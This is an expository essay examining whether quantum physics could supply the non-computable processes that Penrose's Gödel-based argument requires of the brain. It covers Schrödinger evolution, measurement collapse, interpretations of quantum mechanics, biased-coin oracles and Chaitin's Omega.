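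Baez's theorem is probably the most important result in this area for Penrose's argument. It applies to the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons, which account for nearly all of chemistry, including the chemistry of nerve cells. The theorem leaves out magnetism, light and relativity, so it does not cover every detail of a brain, but it covers the physics that most neuroscientists think is relevant.

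Computability does not imply that anyone could do the calculation in practice. The known general methods need computing resources that grow exponentially with the number of particles, and a brain contains more than 10²⁶ particles. Myrvold sets this limit aside by imagining a calculator who can work out any computable function instantly. This idealization is appropriate here because Penrose needs a process that is non-computable, not merely slow to compute.

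### Algorithms that see only samples of a state

A result by Becker and Hansen (2020), in *Computing Solutions of Schrödinger Equations on Unbounded Domains*, seems to contradict all of this. They asked what an algorithm can do if its only information about the starting state is the value of the wave function at sampled points. The algorithm can take any finite number of samples before it answers.

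Becker and Hansen considered the simplest possible system, a free particle on an infinite line. They proved that no single algorithm can calculate the particle's state on a given interval of the line at a given later time, to any desired accuracy, for every computable starting state whose norm is below some fixed limit.

The proof first gives the algorithm a wave function that is zero everywhere. The algorithm reads some samples, all within a distance K of the origin, and correctly answers that the wave function will be close to zero in the interval. The proof then replaces the zero function with a wave packet, a concentrated bundle of waves, that starts much farther away than K and travels fast enough to arrive in the interval at time T. The packet is trimmed to be exactly zero within the distance K, so the algorithm reads the same samples and gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

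The packet and its later state are both computable, since each has an explicit formula that a program written for this packet could evaluate. The proof shows only that no single program can work for all starting states from samples alone. Pour-El and Richards proved a stronger result about sound, that one particular computable wave has a non-computable later state.

In a remark after the theorem, Becker and Hansen do make the stronger claim for quantum mechanics, that the Schrödinger equation "takes computable initial conditions to non-computable functions". The hidden packet doesn't establish this, and at first sight the theorem of Pour-El and Richards rules it out.

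Pour-El and Richards use "computable" differently from Becker and Hansen. For Pour-El and Richards, a state is computable if a machine can approximate it as a whole, so the machine must be able to work out how far from the origin it has to go before the rest of the state is negligible. Becker and Hansen require only that a machine can calculate the function's values. For example, take a function with one bump between 0 and 1, another between 1 and 2, and so on, where the height of the kth bump is 2^(−a(k)), with the same list of halting programs as before. A machine can calculate the value at any point by waiting for the kth halting program to turn up, but it cannot calculate the function's total length, for the same reason that it cannot calculate α. U preserves length, so the later state has the same non-computable length. A starting state that is computable in Becker and Hansen's sense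 can therefore lead to a state that is non-computable in Pour-El and Richards's sense, but the starting state was already non-computable in that second sense.

Physical states cannot have this defect, because their total probability is 1. The zero function, on which the proof relies, is therefore not a possible state of a particle. For a physical state, a machine can add up the probability from the origin outwards and stop when it reaches, say, 0.999999, because whatever lies beyond that point is negligible. To do the adding, it needs some limit on how sharply the wave function can vary between samples.

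Becker and Hansen prove that an algorithm can calculate the state over all of space at time T if it also receives a number that limits how rough the starting state is and how much of it lies far away, with similar limits for the forces. From these limits, it works out the size of a box that the particle has almost certainly not left, then how fine a grid and how short a time step it needs for the desired accuracy. The forces may include the Coulomb attraction of a nucleus. The algorithms are for an idealized machine that handles real numbers exactly, but Becker and Hansen state that small changes would adapt them to Turing machines.

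### Forces that would make U non-computable

Pour-El and Richards's theorem applies only if a single program can calculate the operator's effect on every basic state. An operator can preserve length without meeting this condition, as the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 in *Computable Functions, Quantum Measurements, and Quantum Dynamics*.

Suppose a system has basic states |x, 0⟩ and |x, 1⟩, where x is the number of a program and the second entry is a marker. Define an operator that swaps |x, 0⟩ and |x, 1⟩ if program x halts and leaves them both alone if it doesn't. The operator preserves length, and applying it twice restores the original state, so the mathematics of quantum theory allows it as an example of U. A device that acted this way would be an oracle, because anyone could put in |x, 0⟩, look at the marker afterwards, and learn whether program x halts. Nielsen gave a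 similar example for measurements, with a quantity whose value is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for programs that don't. He concluded that either some physical process can compute what Turing machines cannot, or nature allows only some of the operators and measurements in the formalism.

Ketland noticed that collapse can raise the same issue. Pour-El and Richards proved that a computable operator can have 0 as a measurement result even though none of the states corresponding to that result is computable. If somebody could measure the quantity this operator represents and got 0, collapse would turn a computable state into a non-computable one.

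So the computability of U depends on which forces exist and does not follow from quantum theory alone. Baez's result shows that U is computable for the electrical forces in ordinary matter, and nobody knows of a force that acts like Nielsen's device. But nobody has a theory of the non-computable collapse that Penrose proposes either. Someone who accepted the argument from Gödel's theorem could instead look for an undiscovered kind of force without contradicting the mathematics. Penrose's reason for preferring R must therefore be that physicists already have grounds to think their account of R is incomplete.

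Starting in 2001, the Australian physicist Tien Kieu tried to get a non-computable result from ordinary-looking quantum mechanics by proposing a quantum algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem is to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich had completed the proof that no Turing machine can do this for all equations.

To test whether an equation such as x³ − y² − 2 = 0 has a solution in whole numbers, Kieu would use a system with two kinds of vibration, where x counts the units of energy in one and y the units in the other. The forces would be arranged so that a state with counts x and y has total energy (x³ − y² − 2)². The lowest possible energy is then 0 if the equation has a solution and higher if it has none. Here it is 0, because x = 3 and y = 5 is a solution. To find the lowest-energy state, Kieu would start with a simpler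 system whose lowest-energy state is easy to prepare, and gradually change its forces into the desired ones. If the change is slow enough, the system stays very close to its lowest-energy state. One can then measure x and y and check whether they solve the equation.

How slow is slow enough depends on how close the second-lowest energy comes to the lowest one along the way, and nobody has a way to calculate this for all equations. Kieu proposed a test for success. If the probability of some pair x and y came out above one half, he argued, that pair had to be the lowest state. The mathematician Boris Tsirelson objected to the proposal in the year it appeared, and in 2006 Warren Smith published counterexamples in which a state other than the lowest one passes the test.

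The computability of U is a simpler reason to doubt that any repair would work. For any finite time, a Turing machine can calculate the state of Kieu's system and the probability of each result. If the test were reliable and always eventually succeeded, a Turing machine could simulate the whole procedure and so solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which no Turing machine can do.

### The state at a given time and questions about all time

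Myrvold distinguishes between asking what state a physical system will be in at a given time, such as noon tomorrow, and asking whether it will ever do something, such as leave a certain region. A computable law guarantees computable answers only to the first kind of question. People can build Turing machines from electronic parts, and theorists have designed them from colliding billiard balls and from quantum systems. A computer can work out the state of any such machine after any given number of steps, but no program can decide in every case whether the machine will ever halt. Myrvold regards this sort of non-computability as routine and does not think it shows that physics goes beyond what computers can calculate.

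The best-known quantum example is the spectral gap, which Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf studied in a 2015 paper. They considered a square grid of particles in which each interacts with its neighbours according to the same rule. The gap is the difference between the grid's lowest energy and the next lowest. As the grid grows, the gap may stay above some fixed positive value or shrink towards zero, and the two kinds of material behave very differently at low temperatures. Cubitt and his colleagues showed how to turn any program into a rule of interaction, so that whether the program halts determines whether the gap shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can therefore work out, for every rule of interaction, whether the material has a gap.

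But the undecidable question concerns an infinitely large grid. For any finite grid, a machine can calculate all the energies and the gap between them. The logician Georg Kreisel had suggested looking for a large molecule in which the ratio of the two lowest energies is non-computable, and Baez still listed such questions as open in 1983. Pour-El and Richards later settled Kreisel's question by proving that, under mild conditions, each energy level of a single system is a computable number, although a machine may be unable to produce the whole list of levels in order.

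A mathematician who judges that some computation never stops does so after a finite time. If U governs everything in the mathematician's brain, and the forces and the starting state are computable, a machine can calculate the brain's state at the moment of judgement. The undecidability of long-run questions therefore does not let the brain do anything a machine can't, so Penrose cannot and does not appeal to it.

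### Chaos and approximation in steps

Penrose's own reservations about the premise concern chaotic systems and the separate steps in which computers work.

For classical systems with finitely many moving parts, an old method often shows that computable starting data give a computable future. Earman describes how it works for an ordinary differential equation, which involves rates of change in time only. One starts with a rough guess at the solution, feeds it into the equation to get a better one, and repeats. If nearby states change at nearly the same rate, one can calculate in advance how many rounds will give the desired accuracy. The result holds for chaotic systems too, though they need more digits. It can fail when the equation allows more than one future. In 1979 Pour-El and Richards found an equation of that kind with computable data and no computable solution.

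An actual starting position is unlikely to be a computable number, since most real numbers aren't. Grzegorczyk's definition allows for this because its programs read the digits of x without assuming anything about where they come from. A computable law therefore adds nothing non-computable to what the starting state already contains. Penrose's worry about the weather that will actually occur concerns the starting state, and it would remain however simple the laws were.

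U lacks the sensitivity of classical chaos. If two starting states differ by a small amount, U keeps them exactly that far apart forever, whereas the doubling rule makes any small difference grow at every step. Chaos in the large-scale world still has to come out of quantum theory somehow, but not through the growth of small differences between states. The algorithm of Becker and Hansen follows a continuous change in steps on a grid, and it can fix the size of the error in advance.

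Myrvold thinks the known cases of non-computability come from a sensitivity to starting conditions that is worse than chaos. His example comes from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. Laplace's equation, ∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y² = 0, determines u everywhere if one knows u and its slope in the x direction along the line x = 0. If u is zero on that line and its slope is sin(ny)/n, then for n = 100 the slope is never more than 0.01, but the solution reaches about 10³⁹ at x = 1. Larger values of n make it larger without limit. In a chaotic system, a small enough error stays small for a given time, but in Hadamard's example no error is small enough. A prediction would therefore require perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, so nobody could test it. Myrvold found this kind of discontinuity wherever a computable starting condition led to a non-computable result, including in the focusing of waves.

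He cautions that non-linear laws may behave differently from linear ones. A linear operator is either discontinuous or continuous in a way that a machine can follow. A non-linear law may fall in between, so that small errors in the input cause only small errors in the output, but no program can work out how small the input errors must be for a given accuracy. Mathematicians had hardly explored this possibility when he wrote. Collapse (R) is not linear, and Myrvold mentions Penrose's proposal when he suggests that, if the laws of physics contain any non-computability, a non-linear change to quantum mechanics would be a plausible place for it. Becker and Hansen have since shown that for one non-linear relative of the Schrödinger equation, no algorithm working from samples can determine whether a solution will grow without limit in a finite time.

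This gives Penrose some reason to look at collapse (R) instead of Schrödinger evolution (U), but not much reason to expect a non-computable process there. Newton's equations for three bodies under gravity are non-linear and chaotic, yet a machine can calculate where the bodies will be as long as they do not collide.

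## The measurement problem, and why Penrose takes it to show that quantum theory is incomplete

U is linear and R is not, yet physicists use both to describe a single measurement. They usually avoid a conflict by applying U to the electron and R to the detector's reading. The conflict appears when they apply U to the detector as well.

### A measurement under U alone

Take an electron in the state 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ and a detector whose pointer starts at the zero mark. Gao (2016), in *Meaning of the Wave Function*, gives the standard description of their interaction, which goes back to von Neumann. For a very short time one term in the energy operator outweighs all the others:

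H = g(t) P A

Here A is the measured quantity, with the value 1 for "up" and −1 for "down", P is the pointer's momentum, and g(t) is the strength of the interaction, which rises from zero, falls back to zero and adds up to 1 over the whole period. Solving the Schrödinger equation for this H amounts to applying the operator e^(−iPA/ħ) to the starting state. In quantum theory the operator e^(−iPa/ħ) moves the pointer by a distance a. If we count distances to the left as positive, an "up" electron moves the pointer one unit left and a "down" electron moves it one unit right. Since U is linear, the superposition produces

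0.6 |up⟩|left⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|right⟩

A real detector contains an enormous number of atoms, and nobody knows their exact state. Because U is linear, this unknown state cannot select one reading when the electron is in a superposition of "up" and "down". Let m stand for the exact starting state of the whole detector. If the detector works, its pointer goes left for an "up" electron and right for a "down" electron, whatever m is. So for every m, U turns the superposition into a sum that contains both readings.

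Under R, measuring the same starting state can give either |up⟩|left⟩ or |down⟩|right⟩. Different starting states, such as 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ and 0.6 |up⟩ − 0.8 |down⟩, can also both end as |up⟩|left⟩. U allows neither, because it is deterministic and keeps any two states exactly as far apart as they were at the start.

Tim Maudlin traced the conflict to the assumptions that the quantum state completely specifies a system's physical properties and that the state always evolves linearly, as *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) recounts. If both are true, the detector ends up with no property that could represent a single reading, yet people see single readings. Removing the conflict therefore requires denying that the state is complete, that U always holds, or that only one reading occurs.

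### What decoherence explains

Many physicists look for at least part of the answer in the detector's surroundings. To see why, imagine a measurement on the electron and pointer together, analogous to a horizontal spin measurement on the electron alone. Its two results, "sum" and "difference", correspond to adding or subtracting |up⟩|left⟩ and |down⟩|right⟩ in equal amounts. In the state above, the probability of "sum" is (0.6 + 0.8)²/2 = 0.98. If the pointer were on the left in 36 per cent of cases and on the right in the rest, the probability would be 0.5. So an experiment could in principle show that both readings are present.

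In practice, air molecules and light bounce off the pointer, and where they go next depends on where the pointer is. The state becomes

0.6 |up⟩|left⟩|E₁⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|right⟩|E₂⟩

where E₁ and E₂ are the resulting states of the environment. The probability of "sum" is now 0.5 + 0.48s. The number s is the overlap between E₁ and E₂, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. Suppose that each molecule reduces the overlap by only one per cent. After a thousand molecules s is about 0.00004, and far more than a thousand strike a visible pointer in a fraction of a second. The probability of "sum" is then 0.5 for all practical purposes. This loss of interference is called decoherence.

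Decoherence also explains why detectors give readings such as "left" and "right" instead of combinations of the two. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) treats this as a separate part of the measurement problem, because the final state of electron and pointer does not by itself determine how to divide it into alternatives. Molecules scatter differently off a pointer in different positions, so the surrounding molecules destroy the interference between positions without changing the positions themselves.

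But the full state still has two terms. The evidence that both are present has spread into the air and the light, where nobody can collect it. *A Boundary Condition Perspective on Circuit QED Dispersive Readout* (2025), a paper on reading out superconducting circuits, says that in general all the branches remain after decoherence, and that why an observer finds one of them is a further question. *Emergence* (2025) describes the product of decoherence as a statistical mixture, whereas an individual measurement always has a definite outcome. For our electron, decoherence yields the same two alternatives, with odds of 0.36 and 0.64, whether the pointer goes left or right.

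*The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) notes that one can simulate everything up to and including decoherence with the Schrödinger equation. Decoherence is therefore not the place to look for a non-computable process. But it could help Penrose explain why nobody has noticed the effects of the theory he is looking for. He suggests that random disturbances from the environment swamp those effects in almost all circumstances.

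### Penrose's diagnosis

Penrose denies that U, evolution by the Schrödinger equation, always holds. In the foreword he calls quantum theory "basically self-inconsistent", apart from the difficulty of combining it with general relativity. R, the jump at a measurement, is normally discontinuous, so it cannot be a solution of the Schrödinger equation, and he writes that R "blatantly violates" U.

Penrose expects both U and R to be approximations to a theory that nobody has found. In that theory, U would be extremely accurate for electrons and atoms, but a superposition of two sufficiently different arrangements of mass would decay into one of them by itself, in a time set by gravity. R would be a good approximation to that decay. He points out that distance alone cannot make two alternatives sufficiently different, because experiments have kept photons entangled over more than ten kilometres.

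Penrose compares the change he wants with the step from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's. Almost all the observable predictions stayed the same, but curved space-time replaced gravitational force. He doubts that "tinkering" with the Schrödinger equation would be enough for a change of this size.

Far more physicists agree with Penrose that quantum theory is incomplete than agree that collapse is a physical event. More than 1,100 researchers answered a survey by the journal *Nature* in 2025, and three-quarters of them expected a more complete theory to supersede quantum theory, according to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*. Many physicists suspect that the theory is incomplete because its mathematics cannot describe gravity, which is a different reason from the conflict between U and R. Only about 4 per cent of respondents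 favoured theories in which the wave function collapses by itself. The largest group, 36 per cent, chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the practical approach of many textbooks.

### If U is exact and every reading occurs

The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that U has no exceptions. On this view, known as many worlds, both pointer readings occur, each in its own branch of the quantum state. Penrose agrees that this follows if U always holds, but he regards it as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that the assumption is wrong. He adds that even if many worlds were in some sense correct, it would not describe the world we observe, in which something very like R takes place.

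Everettians have a good reply to the second complaint. Suppose that an observer looks at the pointer, and a friend asks whether she saw it in exactly one position. The state is now

0.6 |up⟩|left⟩|sees left⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩|right⟩|sees right⟩

She answers "yes" in both terms. Since U is linear, she also answers "yes" with certainty in the whole state. So U alone predicts that nobody will report seeing two positions at once. Decoherence prevents the two branches from affecting each other afterwards.

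The remaining complaint is that the view is absurd. Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Nature* that many worlds requires "a dramatic readjustment of our intuitions", which he would expect of a fundamental theory. About 15 per cent of the respondents favoured many worlds. Everettians have a harder problem explaining what the number 0.36 is the probability of, if both results are certain to occur. David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person who knew about the branches would still bet according to the Born rule, but critics doubt that he derived the rule without assuming something equivalent to it.

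If Everett was right, R is not a physical process, so there is no selection of one outcome for a non-computable law to govern. The state of the whole system changes only by U, which Baez's theorem shows is computable for the electrical forces in ordinary matter. An observer still cannot calculate which result she will see, but this does not require a non-computable process. A short program can print every possible sequence of a thousand ups and downs, but its output does not show which one a given observer will remember. Someone who accepted both many worlds and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem would have to look for the non-computable process in U, for example in an undiscovered force.

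### If particles always have positions

In 1952 the physicist David Bohm revived an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. The wave function always obeys U, but it is not a complete description, because every particle also has a definite position. The wave function guides the particles. The velocity of a single particle without spin is

v = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

where m is the particle's mass, ∇ψ is the slope of the wave function at the particle's position, and Im means the imaginary part.

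In *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026) describe a magnet that splits an electron's wave packet into an upper beam for "up" and a lower beam for "down". If the two coefficients are equal, an electron that starts in the top half of the packet goes up and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. If the coefficients are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, the dividing line is higher, and the electron goes up only if it starts in the top 36 per cent of the packet, measured by probability. The detector's pointer also consists of particles with positions, so it is always in one place. The other part of the wave function still exists but no longer affects the particles. R is then a convenient shorthand, because the wave function never collapses.

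The result of the measurement follows from the starting position by a deterministic law, which also appears to be computable. A machine can calculate the wave function, and the velocity formula then needs only slopes and division. If the wave function is smooth and isn't zero where the particles are, the stepwise method for ordinary differential equations should be able to follow them. Landsman (2022) points out in *Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* that the paths may not exist for all times and all starting positions, but that difficulty is separate from the question of what selects an outcome.

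Anything non-computable in Bohm's theory is therefore in the starting positions. To recover the Born rule, Bohmians assume that these positions are "typical", and Barrett and colleagues turn this assumption into a law. They propose that the starting arrangement of all the particles is random in the strict sense that it has no special feature a program could specify. No computable arrangement is random in this sense. They prove that measurement results then have the right frequencies, provided that a program could specify the series of measurements. Without this restriction, a demon who knew where each electron was could tilt each magnet so that the result was always "up".

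Landsman sees this dependence on random starting data as a weakness. He argues that the theory needs an outside "random oracle" to supply the positions, so in practice it is no more deterministic than the Copenhagen interpretation, which leaves the outcomes to a black box. His oracle supplies randomness and does not answer mathematical questions. On either account, the law of motion is computable and the starting positions appear to add only chance, which Penrose thinks would be useless to a mathematician.

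Penrose says little against Bohm's theory in this argument. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Maudlin (1995) complained that the book's objections to the theory were "impossible to decipher". Penrose replied that this was not surprising, since he had not given them there. He knew the theory, though. Penrose (2025) recalls weekly discussions about the foundations of quantum mechanics at Birkbeck College in London in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which Bohm often attended.

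Maudlin finds that Penrose's collapse proposal fits badly with relativity, an objection that can also be raised against Bohm's theory. In Bohm's theory, the motion of one particle can depend instantly on where a distant one is. Penrose's proposal seems to need a single universal time to settle which of two distant measurements causes the collapse. The physicist Antony Valentini, who works on Bohm's theory, thinks its critics are inconsistent. In *The trouble with pilot-wave theory* (2024), he observes that they call it too different from ordinary physics, not different enough, and just quantum physics after all.

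### If the quantum state is only information

Others deny that the quantum state is a physical description at all, complete or not. "There is no quantum world," the physicist Anton Zeilinger said at a 2025 meeting for the centenary of quantum mechanics. He thinks quantum states describe information. On this view, R is no more mysterious than the change in a card player's odds when somebody turns over a card. *A Pragmatist Understanding of Quantum Mechanics* takes a related view, on which one can consistently expect a definite outcome, with probabilities given by the Born rule, relative to a suitable decohering environment. About 17 per cent of respondents to the *Nature* survey favoured views of this general kind.

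The card player's odds, however, describe a card whose face is already fixed. The difference between 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩ and 0.6 |up⟩ − 0.8 |down⟩ changes the results of horizontal measurements, so it seems to belong to the electron and not only to somebody's knowledge of it. In 2012 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph proved a more exact version of this point. If systems have real physical states, and separately prepared systems have independent ones, the quantum state cannot be mere information about them. The theorem does not refute Zeilinger, who can reject its first assumption. Penrose wants a theory of what actually happens, and he is unwilling to give up that aim for the sake of consistency.

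If the quantum state is information, U is a computable method of calculating probabilities. It implies nothing about what, if anything, determines a particular result. A non-computable process in nature would be consistent with this view, but the conflict between U and R would no longer be evidence of a missing law, so it would not help Penrose work out where to look for such a process.

### The inference by elimination

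Even if Penrose is right to reject all three alternatives and collapse is a physical event, his reason for expecting it to be non-computable comes from his argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument is sound and the known deterministic laws are computable, brains must rely on laws nobody has discovered. Penrose calls the gap between the Schrödinger equation and the probabilities of measurement "the biggest gap in physics", according to Closer To Truth's *Roger Penrose and Me*, and it is the only large one he considers relevant to the brain. In an interview quoted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Roger Penrose on Why Consciousness Does Not Compute*, he cautiously calls making sense of quantum mechanics "the most likely place" for the revolution he wants.

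Penrose's argument by elimination works only if his list of candidates is complete. The list consists mainly of laws, but Bohm's theory shows that non-computability could also enter through starting conditions. It could also come from a force inside U that acted as an oracle, though nobody has evidence for one. Neither alternative is very attractive, and Penrose can fairly say that physicists have independent reasons to be dissatisfied with R, so R is a sensible place to look first if something non-computable must exist.

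Maudlin objects to the step before that, from the minds of mathematicians to the physics of their brains. He distinguishes between doing a computation and being something that a computer can simulate. The planets manipulate no symbols, so they do no computations as they orbit the Sun, but a computer can work out their orbits. Similarly, mathematicians might understand things without following an algorithm even if their brains obey computable laws.

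For example, he imagines a program that simulates every particle in Penrose's brain, using the Schrödinger equation and random collapses. The program receives questions about Turing machines as simulated sound, and stops if the simulated Penrose says he is convinced that a machine will never halt. Like the brain simulation in Chalmers's objection, it would accept Π1 sentences as true, although Penrose could never check mathematically that it was sound. Its existence would therefore not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

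Penrose holds that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", and that the methods available to them ought therefore to be knowable. Maudlin can accept this claim about their reasoning. To draw a conclusion about physics, Penrose also has to show that no simulation of the underlying particles could produce such reasoning, and the evidence for that is no stronger than the argument from Gödel's theorem.

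### Three kinds of law for one gap

If only one outcome of a measurement occurs, something must select it. The measurement problem requires only that this selection agree with the Born rule. We can imagine three laws for the results of a long series of measurements on electrons in the state 0.6 |up⟩ + 0.8 |down⟩.

1. Each result is pure chance, with probability 0.36 for "up".

2. For each electron, take the next ten digits of π and put a decimal point in front of them. The result is "up" if the number is less than 0.36.

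3. Do the same with the digits of a number that no machine can calculate, chosen so that its digits pass every statistical test that a program can carry out. Mathematicians have defined such numbers.

The second law is deterministic and computable, and the third is deterministic and non-computable. Neither is a serious proposal, and a real law would also have to coordinate the results of measurements on distant entangled particles. But under all three laws "up" would occur about 36 per cent of the time, as far as anybody could tell, and each law would remove the conflict between U and R equally well. There are more realistic models in which the outcome is not pure chance. *Analog Explorations of Quantum State Measurement* (2026), for instance, contains a model in which a hidden variable's value determines the outcome, though it leaves open what physically switches on the interaction with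 the detector.

Penrose's remarks about the physics do not support the third kind of law. He described a gravitational model in which collapse is entirely random as "extremely close" to his own scheme, and saw no essential incompatibility. In the foreword he suggested that the decay of a superposition might come from chaotic behaviour in some non-linear version of quantum mechanics. A chaotic law can be computable, as the doubling rule is.

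Penrose rules out chance because of his view of the brain, arguing that a random choice could not help anyone understand mathematics. Maudlin argues instead that if mathematicians' conclusions depended on when random collapses happened in their brains, they would disagree with one another. They mostly agree, so random collapses cannot matter much to their conclusions, and a computable theory of collapse would serve as well as any other. Penrose replies that the outcome of a collapse matters, not its timing. This leaves room for a non-computable law that guides every mathematician's brain towards the truth. But his reply assumes that collapse plays a part in mathematical thought, and nothing in the conflict between U and R suggests that it does.

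## Whether random measurement outcomes already escape computation

In one sense, quantum theory already contains something non-computable. Suppose someone measures the spins of electron after electron, each in the state (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2, and writes 1 for "up" and 0 for "down". If the results are pure chance, the endless sequence is almost certainly non-computable. Any given program prints only one sequence. The chance that the first thousand results agree with it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the chance that all of them do is zero. There are infinitely many programs, but they can be listed one by one, so the chance that the results match any of them is at most the sum of these zeros, which is zero.

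Tien Kieu, whose algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem met with counterexamples, calls the production of random numbers "a kind of hypercomputation, albeit a very special kind". But Kieu also points out in *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* (2004) that nobody can reproduce such a sequence, because a second run of the experiment gives different results and only the probabilities stay the same. Penrose wants to replace the chance in R with a "subtle non-computational decision", because he thinks chance would not help a mathematician. He gives little argument for that claim, but a theorem from 1956 supports it.

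### What a coin adds to a computer

A Turing machine that can toss a fair coin may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues proved that the coin does not help with non-computable problems. If the machine answers every question correctly with probability greater than ½, then some ordinary Turing machine always answers correctly.

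Suppose the machine must decide whether 9 is prime. It tosses its coin three times, and the eight equally likely results select a whole-number base from 1 to 8. It raises the base to the fourth power and divides by 9. If 9 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 8 for every base. The remainders for the bases 1 to 8 are 1, 7, 0, 4, 4, 0, 7 and 1. So the machine answers "prime" if it picks 1 or 8 and "not prime" if it picks any of the other six bases, which makes it right with probability ¾.

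An ordinary machine can go through the eight strings of tosses in order and keep a tally for each answer. Base 1 adds ⅛ to "prime". Bases 2 to 6 each add ⅛ to "not prime", bringing its total to ⅝. The machine can then stop and print "not prime", because "prime" can no longer reach a half.

Other programs may toss the coin any number of times, and some strings of tosses may send them into an endless loop. The strings form a tree that branches at every toss. The ordinary machine runs every branch in turn, a few steps at a time, and when a branch stops after k tosses, it adds 2^(−k) to the tally for that branch's answer. Since the right answer has a total probability above ½, finitely many of its branches add up to more than ½, so its tally passes ½ after a finite time. A wrong answer's tally never passes ½, because the two tallies cannot add up to more than 1. In the example, the tally for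 "not prime" would still reach ⅝ if the bases 1 and 8 sent the program into an endless loop.

The theorem would be false if the machine only had to be right half the time, because flipping a coin gives the right answer to any yes-or-no question half the time, even one that no machine can decide.

The ordinary machine may need far longer than the one with the coin, since it may have to work through all 2³⁰⁰ possible results of 300 tosses. Randomness can save time, as when programmers test large numbers for primality with random bases, but the issue here is what can be computed at all. A machine with a coin can simulate a brain that follows U and the textbook version of R, provided that the forces, the starting state and the odds are computable. If, for every program, such a brain had a better than even chance of correctly saying whether the program halts, an ordinary machine could solve the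 halting problem. So Penrose is right that a non-computable mind could not get its powers from pure chance. The argument from Gödel's theorem addresses whether such minds exist.

### A coin with a non-computable bias

The proof depends on computing the weight of each branch. This is still possible if the coin lands heads with probability 0.36 or any other computable number. If the probability is non-computable, the weights can't be computed and the theorem fails.

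The number α from the focusing-wave example has 1 as its nth binary digit if program n halts and 0 if it does not. In *Using biased coins as oracles* (2004), Ord and Kieu show how a machine could solve the halting problem with a coin that lands heads with probability α. The machine tosses the coin many times and uses the proportion of heads to estimate α. After 2^(j+2k−2) tosses, the estimate is within 2^(−k) of α with probability at least 1 − 2^(−j).

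If the estimate is 0.0111111 in binary, the true value could be slightly more than 0.1, and then even the first digit would be wrong. The machine therefore keeps tossing until there is both a 0 and a 1 between the digit it is reading and the last reliable place, so that a small correction cannot change that digit.

By this formula, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ tosses to estimate α to within 2^(−50), even allowing a one-in-four chance of error. At a billion tosses a second this would take about 40 trillion years, so a brain could not use more than the first few digits of α.

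An electron whose coefficient for "up" is √α would be such a coin. But if the forces and the starting state are computable, U gives computable odds, so α would have to come from somewhere else, such as a non-computable constant of nature. Ord and Kieu think this is quite plausible because most real numbers are non-computable, and they say that restricting nature to the computable ones would require a separate physical principle. They note that a bias picked at random between 0 and 1 is non-computable with probability 1, and conclude that such a bias would extend a machine's powers.

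That extension adds very little. A machine with a fair coin can imitate the whole procedure by tossing for the digits of the bias and then simulating the biased coin. The 1956 theorem therefore still applies, and a bias picked at random will almost certainly not help with the halting problem or any other problem chosen in advance. The machine can only print the digits of its own bias. Solving a particular problem would require a bias that encodes the solution. Ord and Kieu concede that preparing electrons with such a bias looks very difficult, since it would require exact knowledge of the equipment and of how the environment disturbs it. In any case, Penrose places the non-computability in the choice between the alternatives, not in their odds.

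### A random sequence that encodes the halting problem

If a collapse law made choices that contained mathematical information, the results could still look random. The clearest example is a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s.

Chaitin's Ω is the probability that a universal machine eventually halts when a fair coin supplies the binary digits of its program. The machine reads the digits one at a time, and the program itself determines where it ends, so no program is the beginning of another. Each program of k digits comes up with probability 2^(−k), so Ω is the sum of 2^(−k) over all the programs that halt. For example, if a toy machine had only three programs, 0, 10 and 11, and only the first and last halted, its Ω would be ½ + ¼ = 0.75.

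Anyone who knows that the toy machine's Ω is 0.75 can work out which of its programs halt. They run all three and add up the weights of those that have stopped. When the total reaches 0.75, they know that program 10 will run for ever. The same method works for a real universal machine. Someone who knows the first n binary digits of Ω runs all programs in parallel until the total reaches the number those digits represent. As with α, any program of n digits or fewer that is still running then will never halt, because its weight would push the total above Ω.

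This also makes the digits impossible to compress. From the first n digits, one can find every halting program of up to n digits and print the first string that none of them outputs. No program of up to n digits can print that string. But if a program much shorter than n digits printed the first n digits of Ω, adding the instructions for finding the string would give a program of up to n digits that printed it, since those instructions have a fixed length. Hence there is a constant c such that, for every n, the shortest program for the first n digits of Ω has at least n − c digits.

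Mathematicians call an infinite sequence with this property algorithmically random, and it passes every computable test of randomness. Such a test works like a betting strategy. A gambler starts with some money and bets at fair odds on each digit in turn, using a program that takes the earlier digits as input. If the sequence is algorithmically random, no such program can make the gambler's winnings grow without limit. The digits of α are not algorithmically random, because a gambler can wait for the number of a program that plainly halts, such as one that prints "1" and stops, bet everything on the digit 1, and double the money each time. Ω contains the same information as α, but in a form that gives the gambler no advantage.

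Answers hidden in apparently random digits are very slow to extract. The method for decoding Ω waits for a total to be reached, and the waiting time grows faster than any function a machine can compute. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in the 1980s that this difficulty is general, because no program can extract the solution of the halting problem from an algorithmically random sequence within a time limit that a machine could calculate in advance. If collapse results always passed every computable test of randomness, they could contain the answers to all of Penrose's Π1 sentences, but mathematicians could not count on getting them out in any reasonable time. A collapse law useful to brains would probably have to depart from pure chance somewhere, perhaps only in brains, and a sufficiently clever test would in principle detect the departure.

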